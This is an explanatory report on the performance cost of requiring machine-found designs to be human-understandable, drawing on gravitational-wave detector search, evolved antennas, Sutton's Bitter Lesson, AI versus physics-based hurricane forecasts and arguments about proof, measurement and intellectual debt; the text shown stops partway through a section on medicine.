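# Machine-Found Designs That Outperform Human-Understandable Ones, and What They Show About the Cost of Requiring Understanding

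## What counts as an illegible design, and how its advantage is measured

Engineers usually build complicated things by dividing them into parts and giving each part a job. They can also have a program try many candidate designs, measure how well each one works, and build on the best. Such programs have produced circuits, antennas, chess evaluations, compiled code, and rules for running computer networks. Some of the results work better than anything people had designed for the same purpose, and some of those are very hard to explain. Anyone who insists on understanding a design before using it may therefore have to settle for a worse one. People disagree about how much worse, partly because they mean different things by "understanding" and partly because they compare machine-found designs with alternatives of very different quality.

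A design is legible if a competent engineer can explain its parts and their roles well enough to predict its behaviour in new conditions. It is opaque if it works but nobody can yet explain it that way. An opaque design can become legible after enough study, without any change to the design itself.

### One instrument, designed in two ways

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects gravitational waves, the slight distortions of space that colliding black holes send out. Each of its two detectors is L-shaped, with arms four kilometres long. A beam splitter sends laser light down both arms, mirrors send it back, and a passing wave shows up as a tiny difference between the arms' lengths. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* describes how physicists added the other main parts over several decades, each for a known purpose. Extra mirrors make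 the light cross each arm about 300 times, which gives an effective arm length of roughly 1,200 kilometres. A mirror at the input returns escaping light to the instrument, which raises the power without a stronger laser. Another at the output changes the range of frequencies the detector responds to. An engineer who knows what each mirror does can predict roughly how changing one would affect the detector.

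*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and light sources in which as many as 463 adjustable numbers set every distance, reflectivity and laser power. Making a mirror fully transparent removes it, so changing the numbers can change the whole layout. A program called Urania adjusted the numbers to improve the detector's simulated sensitivity. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors.

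Adhikari told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". His group cleaned them up and spent months working out how one of the designs worked, until it was largely legible. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before detection, probably using a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried.

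### The search loop

In this report, "search" means any automatic procedure that proposes candidate designs, gives each a numerical score and builds on the highest-scoring ones. It optimises only what the score measures.

A genetic algorithm is the easiest kind to follow. Suppose the task is to shape a wire antenna, and twelve numbers give the positions of its bends. The program generates fifty antennas with random bends and scores each by simulating how strongly it would transmit in the required directions. It keeps the better half and replaces the rest with new antennas, each made by mixing the numbers of two "parents" from the half it kept and adding small random changes. Then it scores the antennas again and repeats the process. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, ran one loop of about this size for at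 most 100 rounds.

The genetic algorithm does not divide an antenna into parts or assign them roles. A bend survives because antennas that have it score well, and it may help only in combination with several other bends. Human designers avoid such entanglement because they could not keep track of it, but in a genetic algorithm it does not lower a design's score unless somebody adds a penalty for it.

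Gradient training suits designs whose score changes smoothly with the numbers that define them. The program calculates which small change to all the numbers together would raise the score fastest, makes that change and repeats. Urania relies mainly on this method. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights, are also mainly trained this way. Reinforcement learning improves a rule for choosing actions by making an action more likely when a higher reward followed it. It suits games and control problems where the score arrives only after a long series of moves.

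### Opaque object, opaque reason, opaque process

People who call a machine-found design a black box may mean that nobody can explain the finished object, that nobody knows why it works so well, or that nobody understands the process that found it. A design can be opaque in only one of these ways.

People can understand the process that produces a neural network without understanding the network itself. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn what those lines do. Training then yields millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know of no one who can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*,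 make the same distinction using two terms from the philosopher Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know and can follow the procedure that governs it, and structurally transparent if they can see how the code carries out that procedure. The training process is transparent in both senses, but the trained network is not transparent in either.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, think this understates how opaque the training process is. They argue that knowing the training procedure does not explain a particular run. The path that the weights take depends on their random starting values, on feedback from one update to the next and on the training data, and researchers who can record every step still struggle to explain what they see. That seems right, and it means that researchers can understand the training code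 without understanding what happened when it ran.

An opaque process can also produce something people have good reason to trust. Duede and Davey give the example of a mathematical proof from a neural network. Nobody knows how the network arrived at the proof, but a simple, well-understood program can confirm that each step follows.

The reason for a design's success can stay hidden even when the object fits on one line. Language models contain layers that multiply their input by a table of weights and pass the result through a simple function. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested "gated" layers, which make two such products and multiply them together, entry by entry:

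gated output = (P × input) ⊙ φ(W × input)

P and W are tables of weights, φ is the simple function, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. With the same number of weights and amount of computation, the best gated layer lowered the error on unseen text from 1.677 to 1.633 on a logarithmic scale. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence".

Developers adopted the layer widely anyway. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still described the reasons for its advantage as unclear, but partly explained them. The paper studies the matrix that governs how quickly training reduces error in a simplified two-layer network. The number of training steps grows roughly in line with the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For random inputs, gating shrinks that ratio from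 the order of n/d to the order of n/d², where n is the number of training examples and d the number of values in each. Experiments on larger models fit this account, since gating sped up training but had little effect on the gap between performance on training data and on new data. This layer was proposed by a person rather than found by a search, but the case shows that a legible design can work for reasons nobody knows.

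Evolved antennas present the opposite case. The antenna from Lohn and colleagues has an odd, organic-looking shape that an expert would probably not draw, but the equations behind its behaviour are known, and a standard electromagnetic simulator scored every candidate. A trustworthy simulator can partly substitute for an explanation, because an engineer can calculate how the antenna will behave at an untested angle without being able to say what any one bend is for.

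### The price of legibility

The price of legibility is the performance that people give up by using the best legible design instead of the best design available, on the same task and with comparable effort on both. As a relative gap:

price of legibility = (best available − best legible) ÷ best legible

An advantage of 0.2 means that the best available design scores 20 per cent higher than the best legible one. Language-model researchers call this kind of gap a "legibility tax". *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) measured it, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried to remove it.

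*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) explains why requiring understanding might reduce performance. It treats the requirement as a restriction that limits the search to a subset of the designs it could otherwise consider. The best design in the subset can equal the best in the whole set but cannot beat it. The performance lost to the requirement is therefore never negative, and it is zero if the best design overall is legible.

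Legibility also comes in degrees, so *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) uses a curve showing the best accuracy attainable at each level of interpretability. A single percentage describes one point on such a curve. As a rough example, Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity to get a simpler version of a detector for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. By the formula, the more complex design has an advantage of at most 100 per cent, because a better simple layout may exist.

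The percentage also depends on which quantity is reported. If one program takes ten seconds and another twelve, the first is 20 per cent faster but takes 17 per cent less time. The volume of space that a gravitational-wave detector can survey grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so Krenn and colleagues could report the same improvement in one design as 4.1 times more sensitivity on average or as a 68.7-fold increase in the expected rate of detections. On a scale with no natural zero, such as chess ratings, only the difference in points is meaningful, not the percentage.

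### What a fair measurement needs

Both designs have to do the same task to the same standard. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research in which neural networks and similar methods solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Many articles compared the speed of a low-accuracy learned solver with that of a standard method running at high accuracy. Standard methods also run faster at lower accuracy, so this comparison can credit the learned solver with a speedup that the standard method could match. McGreivy and Hakim ask for comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time.

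A fair comparison also requires comparable effort on the machine-found design and on the baseline it is measured against, because a neglected baseline inflates the gap. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60, or 79 per cent, used a weak baseline. They repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly well-known ones on fairly simple problems, with a stronger standard method, which beat the learned solver in seven. Krenn and colleagues took more care, tuning more than 50 settings of the Voyager design for each target before claiming a gain. For a general-purpose detector, Urania's best improvement fell from 6.8-fold over the original Voyager to 4.2-fold over the tuned one. For low-frequency signals, it fell from 9.5-fold to 2.2-fold.

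The new method can also be the neglected one. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a language model's weights during training), warns that a new method may look bad if it runs with the old method's settings. Human and machine effort also have no common unit. Physicists have been refining LIGO for about 40 years, and nobody knows how many hours of processor time that equals.

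A fair test also needs new conditions. The discovery conditions are the hardware, data, opponents or network settings on which the search found and scored its design, and a search can exploit their quirks. When Krenn and colleagues scored detectors at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. An evolved circuit for telling two tones apart worked less well on a second chip of the same model. Machine-learning researchers guard against this with a test set, which is data they keep out of training, but if the test set comes from the same source as the training data, they still can't tell what will happen when the source changes.

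Differences in tuning effort and test conditions can distort the same comparison. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows this for optimisers, though its comparison has little to do with legibility. Published work had claimed that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual choice, AdamW. Adjusting a single setting in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best new optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast on small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion weights.

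Finally, the score has to include what users care about. The main comparisons by Krenn and colleagues covered quantum noise and laser noise but left out thermal noise, the jitter of warm mirror coatings. When they calculated thermal noise for their simplified designs, those with very short cavities had far too much and had to be optimised again with a minimum length of five metres. Adhikari's estimate of the gain for the real instrument is also much smaller than the simulated multiples. He told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive if these ideas had been available from the start.

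### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A city controls its traffic lights with a short set of rules that its engineers understand, and 1,000 vehicles an hour pass through the centre. A contractor trains a neural network to control the lights in a simulation of last spring's traffic. In that simulation, 1,200 vehicles an hour pass through, and the contractor announces a 20 per cent improvement.

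The city's engineers then tune the timings in the rules without changing the rules themselves. A program tries thousands of values, using as many simulator runs as the network's training took. The tuned rules move 1,100 vehicles, so the gap is now (1,200 − 1,100) ÷ 1,100, or about 9 per cent. More than half of the headline figure came from comparing a trained network with untuned rules.

Next they run both controllers on autumn traffic, which is new to both. The network drops to 1,120 vehicles and the rules to 1,080, a gap of just under 4 per cent. If those rules are the best legible controller anyone can find and the network is the best controller of any kind, that gap is how much performance a city whose traffic changes with the seasons gives up by requiring legibility.

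The autumn test could have turned out worse for the rules. If their figure had dropped to 950 vehicles while the network's stayed at 1,120, the network's advantage would have been 18 per cent, close to what the contractor first announced.

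## The view that requiring understanding costs a great deal

Some researchers would expect the gap in the invented city to keep growing. They argue that as computation gets cheaper, programs that search and learn will keep improving, and designs that people can explain will fall further behind. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge "by a large margin".

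### Why built-in knowledge falls behind

Sutton starts with the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers. With a fixed amount of computation, building in what people know about a problem is one of the few ways to improve a program, and at first it helps. Within a few years, researchers can afford far more computation. Sutton argues that the built-in knowledge has by then complicated the program in ways that make the extra computation harder to use. Researchers have also spent time on it that they could have spent on search and learning. The knowledge-based program stops improving, and a more general one overtakes it.

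He gives four examples. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that needed much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once designed detectors for edges and other features by hand. Modern neural networks learn their own detectors and keep only a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image.

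Sutton expects the pattern to continue because the world is too complicated for anyone to write down. Researchers try to build simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry into their systems, but he writes of these subjects that "their complexity is endless". He thinks researchers should build in only the methods for discovering such things.

### From built-in knowledge to a price of legibility

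Sutton is writing about what researchers put into a program, whereas the loss from requiring understanding depends on whether people can explain the resulting design. People can explain Deep Blue, which looked ahead through many possible moves, scored the resulting positions and picked the best line. Sutton himself calls this approach "simpler" than the knowledge-based ones it beat. By contrast, a trained convolutional network is opaque, even though a person chose the convolution for a reason that can be stated in a sentence.

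A general search can also produce a result people can understand. For example, a program could try millions of short lists of yes-or-no questions and keep the one that best predicts which patients will recover. The program would use no medical knowledge, but a doctor could still read the list it chose.

Someone could therefore accept everything Sutton says and still believe that requiring legibility doesn't reduce performance. The argument that it reduces performance a great deal also needs the premise that the best designs a large search can find are usually too complicated to explain. Sutton's remarks about complexity support this premise. If recognising a cat reliably takes thousands of weak clues that affect one another, a network that uses all of them will be hard to explain, and a rule short enough to explain will have to ignore most of them. More computation lets a search use more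 clues but doesn't help people keep track of them, so on this account, requiring legibility sacrifices more performance as computers get faster.

That is plausible, but Sutton's examples can't show how much requiring understanding hurts performance. Cook notes in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* that readers have to get past the opening claim to find out "compared to what". Sutton mostly compares knowledge-based programs with rivals that used far more computation, so the comparison is uneven. Sutton could reply that the losing programs would have wasted the extra computation. He may be right, but his essay contains no experiment that tests this.

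### Doing without explanations

The statistician Leo Breiman compared interpretable and opaque models more directly in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He wrote that most statisticians assumed a fairly simple equation for how nature had produced the data, fitted it and drew conclusions from its coefficients. A small minority, with whom Breiman sided, treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well on new data. He gave decision trees, each a single branching series of questions, an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His own method, the random forest, takes a vote among many trees grown with some randomness. He gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

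Breiman also argued that simple models can fail people who want explanations for their own sake. If a simple equation predicts badly, a statistician may learn about the equation from its coefficients but very little about nature. Insisting on legibility can then produce explanations that are easy to follow but wrong. This is a strong argument against legible designs that fit poorly, but a weaker one when a legible design predicts nearly as well as an opaque one. A single decision tree is also fairly easy to outperform.

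David Weinberger, who writes about technology and philosophy, goes further in essays such as *Optimization over Explanation* (2018). He thinks many events depend on so many interacting details that no person could follow an explanation of them. If self-driving cars greatly reduced road deaths, he would not give up part of that gain to make each car's decisions explainable. He wants the public to decide what the cars should optimise and then check whether they achieve it.

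His proposal depends heavily on those checks. An agency that watches results without understanding the design may learn about a flaw only when the results get worse, which is tolerable for film recommendations but much less so for evacuation orders.

### The human work inside the successes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week after the essay appeared. His reply, *A Better Lesson*, argues that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the job. Engineers chose convolution so that a network would not have to learn separately that a cat on the left of a picture is still a cat on the right. They also design the network's layout and training procedure, and people collect and label the examples. Brooks blames some failures on missing knowledge. One network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, and he points out that nothing in it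 corrected for the way lighting changes the colours a camera records. He wants comparisons between solutions to account for their total cost, including electricity and human effort.

Later work on vision partly supports Sutton. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) tested a network that lacked most of the built-in structure of convolutional networks. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after hundreds of millions. The built-in knowledge stopped helping once there was enough data, much as Sutton had described.

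Language models are harder to classify, even for Sutton. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said they use huge amounts of computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually.

Brooks makes a good case that human knowledge still matters, but this does little to show that requiring understanding sacrifices less performance, because people can design a network's layout carefully and still not understand the trained network. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks a more useful question about where Sutton's lesson stops applying. A Go program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result from every game, while many engineering problems provide far fewer scores and less reliable ones.

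### Hurricane forecasts as a test

Weather forecasts can be scored in large numbers, because forecasters find out within days whether they were right and the archives go back decades. There are also strong human-understandable models to compare against. These physics-based models solve equations for the movement and heating of air on a grid, with approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as thunderstorms. Meteorologists know what each part represents, though nobody could do the arithmetic by hand. Better physics, observations and computers have added about a day of useful forecast per decade, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

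Google DeepMind trained a neural network on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the network's three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The network uses a 28-kilometre grid, although specialists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required a much finer one. The company calls the network's accuracy at that resolution an open research question. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, quoted in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), said of such models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," and said the same of the forecasts they get wrong.

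After each season, the US National Hurricane Center compares forecasts with the paths storms took. The table gives average errors for 2025 from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which scored every method on the same set of forecasts.

| Average track error, nautical miles | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
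|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| HCCA (blend of models) | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| European Centre's physics-based model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| Number of forecasts | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

News reports usually compare Google DeepMind with the official forecast, but the forecasters could see AI models' output when they wrote it, so the comparison likely understates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a forecast method people can understand. Using the European Centre's model as the baseline likely overstates the loss, because that model produces a single run, while the Google DeepMind figure averages many runs, and averaging tends to reduce position errors.

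HCCA is a better choice. It weights the forecasts of other models by their past performance and corrects their recurring errors, a method that is easy to explain. The 2025 figures give the cleaner comparison because the Center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its blends only in 2026. At three days, the DeepMind model's track error was 24 per cent lower than HCCA's in the Atlantic and 21 per cent lower in the eastern Pacific. At five days, it was 28 per cent lower in the eastern Pacific but 7 per cent higher in the Atlantic. The five-day samples are small, and many of the forecasts concern the same few storms, so the difference between the oceans may not mean much. The three-day figures suggest that a forecaster who refused to use opaque models in 2025 would have given up about a fifth of the attainable accuracy on storm tracks.

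The lead continued into 2026. In WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Lowry reports that by 6 September Google DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's. Part of that gap is deliberate. The Center's forecasters give up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, Google DeepMind had the lowest average error, but its predicted track swung back and forth, which average error doesn't measure. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

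The Center has kept its physics-based models. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, says in an AFP report published by eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists decide which ones to trust for a given storm and blend them. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of extreme weather and found some of the largest and most consistent gains in systems that combine physics with machine learning. The best available forecast may therefore come from a system that people can partly understand.

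### Storm strength and record-breaking weather

The advantage is much smaller for a storm's strength than for its track. In the Atlantic in 2025, Google DeepMind's model and the official forecast had the same average error in wind speed at three days, 14.6 knots. In the eastern Pacific at five days, HAFS, a legible, physics-based model designed for hurricanes, had a smaller error than Google DeepMind's model, 12.0 knots against 16.7.

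The size of Google DeepMind's advantage also depends on the baseline. One of the company's charts compares its three-day forecasts of storm strength with those of HWRF, an older physics-based hurricane model. In Cangialosi and colleagues' figures for the Atlantic in 2025, Google DeepMind's three-day error was 23 per cent lower than HWRF's but only 10 per cent lower than that of HAFS, HWRF's successor.

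Learned models' weakness at forecasting storm strength may be fairly easy to fix. The European Centre's learned model, AIFS, badly underestimated the strength of strong storms. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) added a simple correction to its output and produced forecasts competitive with the best in operational use, from 12 hours to seven days ahead. The language model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the correction in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

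Weather more extreme than any in the training data is a harder test for learned models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, identified every heat, cold and wind record in 2020 that went beyond the values in the learned models' training data. There were 162,751 heat records alone, counting each grid cell and month separately. Most of the learned models were more accurate than the European Centre's physics-based model on average weather, but the physics-based model did better on the records at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, which Zhang and colleagues liken to a soft cap on the models' predictions.

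Those were older models that each gave a single forecast. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer ones that produce many possible forecasts, including FGN, the kind of network that Google DeepMind uses for hurricanes. For about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble did. Its advantage was larger around cyclones than over the whole globe, which is encouraging for learned models because cyclones are rare in the training data. But FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble's forecasts of those winds were closer to the actual speeds.

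### Physics in the training data

Brooks's objection applies to these models too. Most of them train on reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather that use a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. Brown points out that physics-based models built the baseline for training the AI ones. The learned models usually also need physics at the start of each forecast because, as *HealDA* (2026) explains, they begin from an estimate of current conditions that a traditional system prepares.

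This can also bias the scoring. Messori and colleagues note that studies often check forecasts against ERA5, the same reanalysis the models were trained on, and that an advantage measured this way can disappear when the forecasts are checked against weather station readings. The hurricane figures largely avoid this problem because the Center scores all forecasts against its own reconstruction of each storm's path.

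Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, tested how well a network can forecast without a reanalysis. Their model, GraphDOP, learned only from observations such as satellite readings and station reports. In June 2022, in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, its forecasts of temperature near the ground started with a typical error of 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the European Centre's physics-based model, and remained more accurate until about day four. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the physics-based model was better. The models were compared at the same resolution, which is coarser than the European Centre's model normally uses and may have put that model at a disadvantage near the ground. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) also describes a significant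 gap between observation-only systems and the physics-based ones in daily use.

So the best learned forecasts still depend a good deal on human knowledge of physics, which counts against a strict reading of Sutton. This matters much less to how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model that people can understand. Google DeepMind's opaque model predicts a storm's three-day track more accurately than HCCA does, wherever its training data came from. But a weather service that shut down its physics-based models to save money might also cut off the data that the learned models depend on.

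### What would count against the view

One hurricane forecast badly by an AI model would be weak evidence against this view. The National Weather Service says that AI models gave very valuable early guidance on Hurricane Melissa in 2025 and that traditional models did better in other cases. Finding more human design inside a successful network would also do little to refute the view.

A more serious challenge would come from an understandable design that performed as well as a machine-found one when its designers had the same data, computation and time for tuning. Engineers could, for instance, automatically tune the approximate formulas in a physics-based model on the archive that Google DeepMind used. If that model matched the track errors of Google DeepMind's model over several seasons, and meteorologists could still say what each part did, then requiring understanding would sacrifice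 almost no accuracy in forecasting hurricane tracks. If the two still matched after both teams had ten times the computation, that would also cast doubt on the claim that the loss grows with computing power.

The view would also be weaker if opaque designs kept losing their lead in unfamiliar conditions, as Zhang and colleagues found with one generation of weather models. If newer models have the same fault, their average scores will overstate their value, and increasingly so, because a warming climate breaks records more often.

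## The views that the cost is small, temporary or beside the point

In 2025, an opaque design beat understandable ones by about a fifth at forecasting hurricane tracks three days ahead, one of the better-measured cases of such a gap. Some people who doubt that requiring understanding sacrifices much performance suspect that most reported gaps of this size would shrink in a fair comparison. Others accept the gap but expect people to close it by studying what the machine found. Still others would rely on proofs or measurements instead of requiring an explanation.

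### Weak rivals and memorable cases

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) explains how researchers can favour their own new method without meaning to. They may not know how to run the rival methods properly, may prepare the data in a way that happens to suit the new method, or may leave out the best competitors. In their review of fluid-flow solvers, McGreivy and Hakim found that articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains than articles with weak baselines.

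Recent work on code evolution supports this suspicion. In these systems, a language model keeps rewriting programs, building on those that score well. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared an elaborate code evolution system, ShinkaEvolve, with much simpler ways of sampling programs from a language model. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. One of the simple methods matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. On one problem, where lower numbers are better, every method improved the best known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers restated the problem so that the search covered more possibilities, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly 20 times as large as the first.

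The simple methods are themselves searches, so that result is weak evidence about legibility. In another, more relevant experiment, Gideoni and colleagues had several systems search for the best procedure for answering maths competition questions with a language model. All the procedures the systems first found did worse on new questions than a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. The searches had scored candidates on so few questions that they mostly picked ones that had done well by chance.

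Fair comparisons can still mislead if people hear only about the striking ones. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compiled *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, one of the best-known collections of odd machine-found designs. They asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they called a "greatest hits" collection. Journals filter results too. Of the 82 articles that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed, 76 claimed that the learned solver won and only four that it lost. McGreivy recalls in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* that his failed attempts with one popular kind of solver ended up on a poster at an obscure conference.

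Retelling only the largest results can exaggerate how much worse legible designs perform. Suppose 100 teams each compare a machine-found design with the best legible one. The true loss in performance from choosing the legible design is zero in 80 of the projects and 20 per cent in the other 20, so the average is 4 per cent. Every measurement is wrong by 10 percentage points, with half too high and half too low in each group. If people retell only results above 25 per cent, they retell ten cases, all with a measured loss of 30 per cent. Someone who estimates the average loss from those cases will put it at 30 per cent, more than seven times the true figure.

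Measuring the ten famous designs again would lower the estimate from 30 per cent to 20. Lowering it further to 4 per cent would require information about the 90 projects that nobody talks about. People are also more likely to talk about searches that produce strange designs than about those that produce a slightly better-tuned version of a familiar layout, so good performance and opacity can look more closely linked than they are.

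The famous cases are still useful despite the selection effect. One well-measured case is enough to show that requiring understanding can greatly reduce performance, and a hurricane forecaster needs the figure for hurricanes, not an average over all of engineering. Large performance gaps can also go unpublicized, since a firm that makes money from an opaque trading program has little reason to describe it.

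Anyone who thinks that requiring understanding sacrifices little performance has to deny that the best designs are usually too complicated to explain, which is the premise that turns Sutton's bitter lesson into an argument about legibility. They also have to deny that people could improve their own designs much by studying the machine's, because having much to learn would imply a large gap in performance. They can still accept that a proof is enough to trust a design. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a related case for models that people can understand from the start.

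### Answers first, explanations later

On one view, requiring understanding imposes a delay, and the loss depends on how long it lasts. Study can make an opaque design understandable, and once engineers can explain the best design available, the requirement no longer sacrifices performance. Adhikari's group needed months to reach that understanding for one gravitational-wave detector. Chess grandmasters have learned concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program. Lehman and colleagues note that readers can understand many of their surprising results afterwards, and warn that hindsight may make the surprise hard to appreciate.

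In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Zittrain uses the title phrase for the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why. He compares it to a loan because people benefit from an answer before they have explained it. Drug companies have long tested many substances, kept the ones that help and sometimes learned the mechanism later. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug Provigil still lists its mechanism as unknown.

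Aspirin shows how long it can take to explain why something works. Aspirin tablets went on sale in 1900. Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, but *Aspirin*, a review of the drug's history, credits the pharmacologist John Vane with showing in 1971 that the drug suppresses the production of prostaglandins. A regulator who insisted on knowing the mechanism first would have kept the tablets from patients for about 70 years.

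Unlike aspirin, which stayed the same while people studied it, machine-found designs keep changing. If they improve by 4 per cent a year and people need three years to explain each one, the best design that people understand is always three years out of date. The gap is roughly the annual improvement multiplied by the years of delay, or about 12 per cent, and it persists even though every design is eventually explained. Across a whole field, the gap is temporary only if explanation speeds up or the designs stop improving.

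Zittrain himself doesn't assume that people will eventually find the missing theories. Companies own much of the data and many of the models and may be satisfied with answers alone, while academics who would look for a theory can't get access. He proposes keeping a public record of where society depends on unexplained answers, and placing widely used data and algorithms in escrow so that researchers can study them. He is content for people to enjoy a machine-invented pizza recipe without knowing why it works, but he worries much more about unexplained health predictions.

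He worries that, without a theory, people can't easily predict how a system will handle unusual inputs. For example, students at MIT painted a 3D-printed turtle so that Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle. He also worries that systems can interact badly. On Amazon, one bookseller's program set its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, while the rival's program set its price at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and a used book about flies reached $1.7 million. This example is weaker support for legibility than it seems, because anyone could have understood either pricing rule, but nobody was watching what the two did together.

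People who expect requiring understanding to limit performance only temporarily must assume that someone can eventually understand the best designs. They must also assume that the performance gap between those designs and the ones people already understand is largely real, since otherwise there would be little to learn. Finally, they must assume that an explanation is still useful when a design has a proof or a good test record. If it weren't, nobody would have a reason to look for one later.

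### Proof or measurement instead of understanding

Someone can accept that the performance gap is large and permanent and still deny that it matters. On this view, people need assurance that a design does what they want, and understanding the design is only one way to get it. Its proponents argue that people lose nothing by leaving a design unexplained if a proof or measurement shows that it meets a complete specification, a precise statement of everything the design must do.

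Software engineers have a well-developed version of this argument. In formal verification, a program called a proof checker checks a proof that a piece of code meets its specification on every possible input. Writing such proofs used to take a lot of work. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) recounts that the proof for the small operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. He expected language models to reduce that work to very little. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. He would then let AI write both the code and the proof, and nobody would need to look at the code, just as programmers don't read what a compiler produces.

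Proofs are rare in medicine, so the argument rests on measurement. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019, starting from the ideal of an expert who can justify every decision from knowledge of causes. That ideal suits structural engineers, who know most of what determines whether a bridge will stand. Doctors know far less about the causes they deal with. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled explanation.

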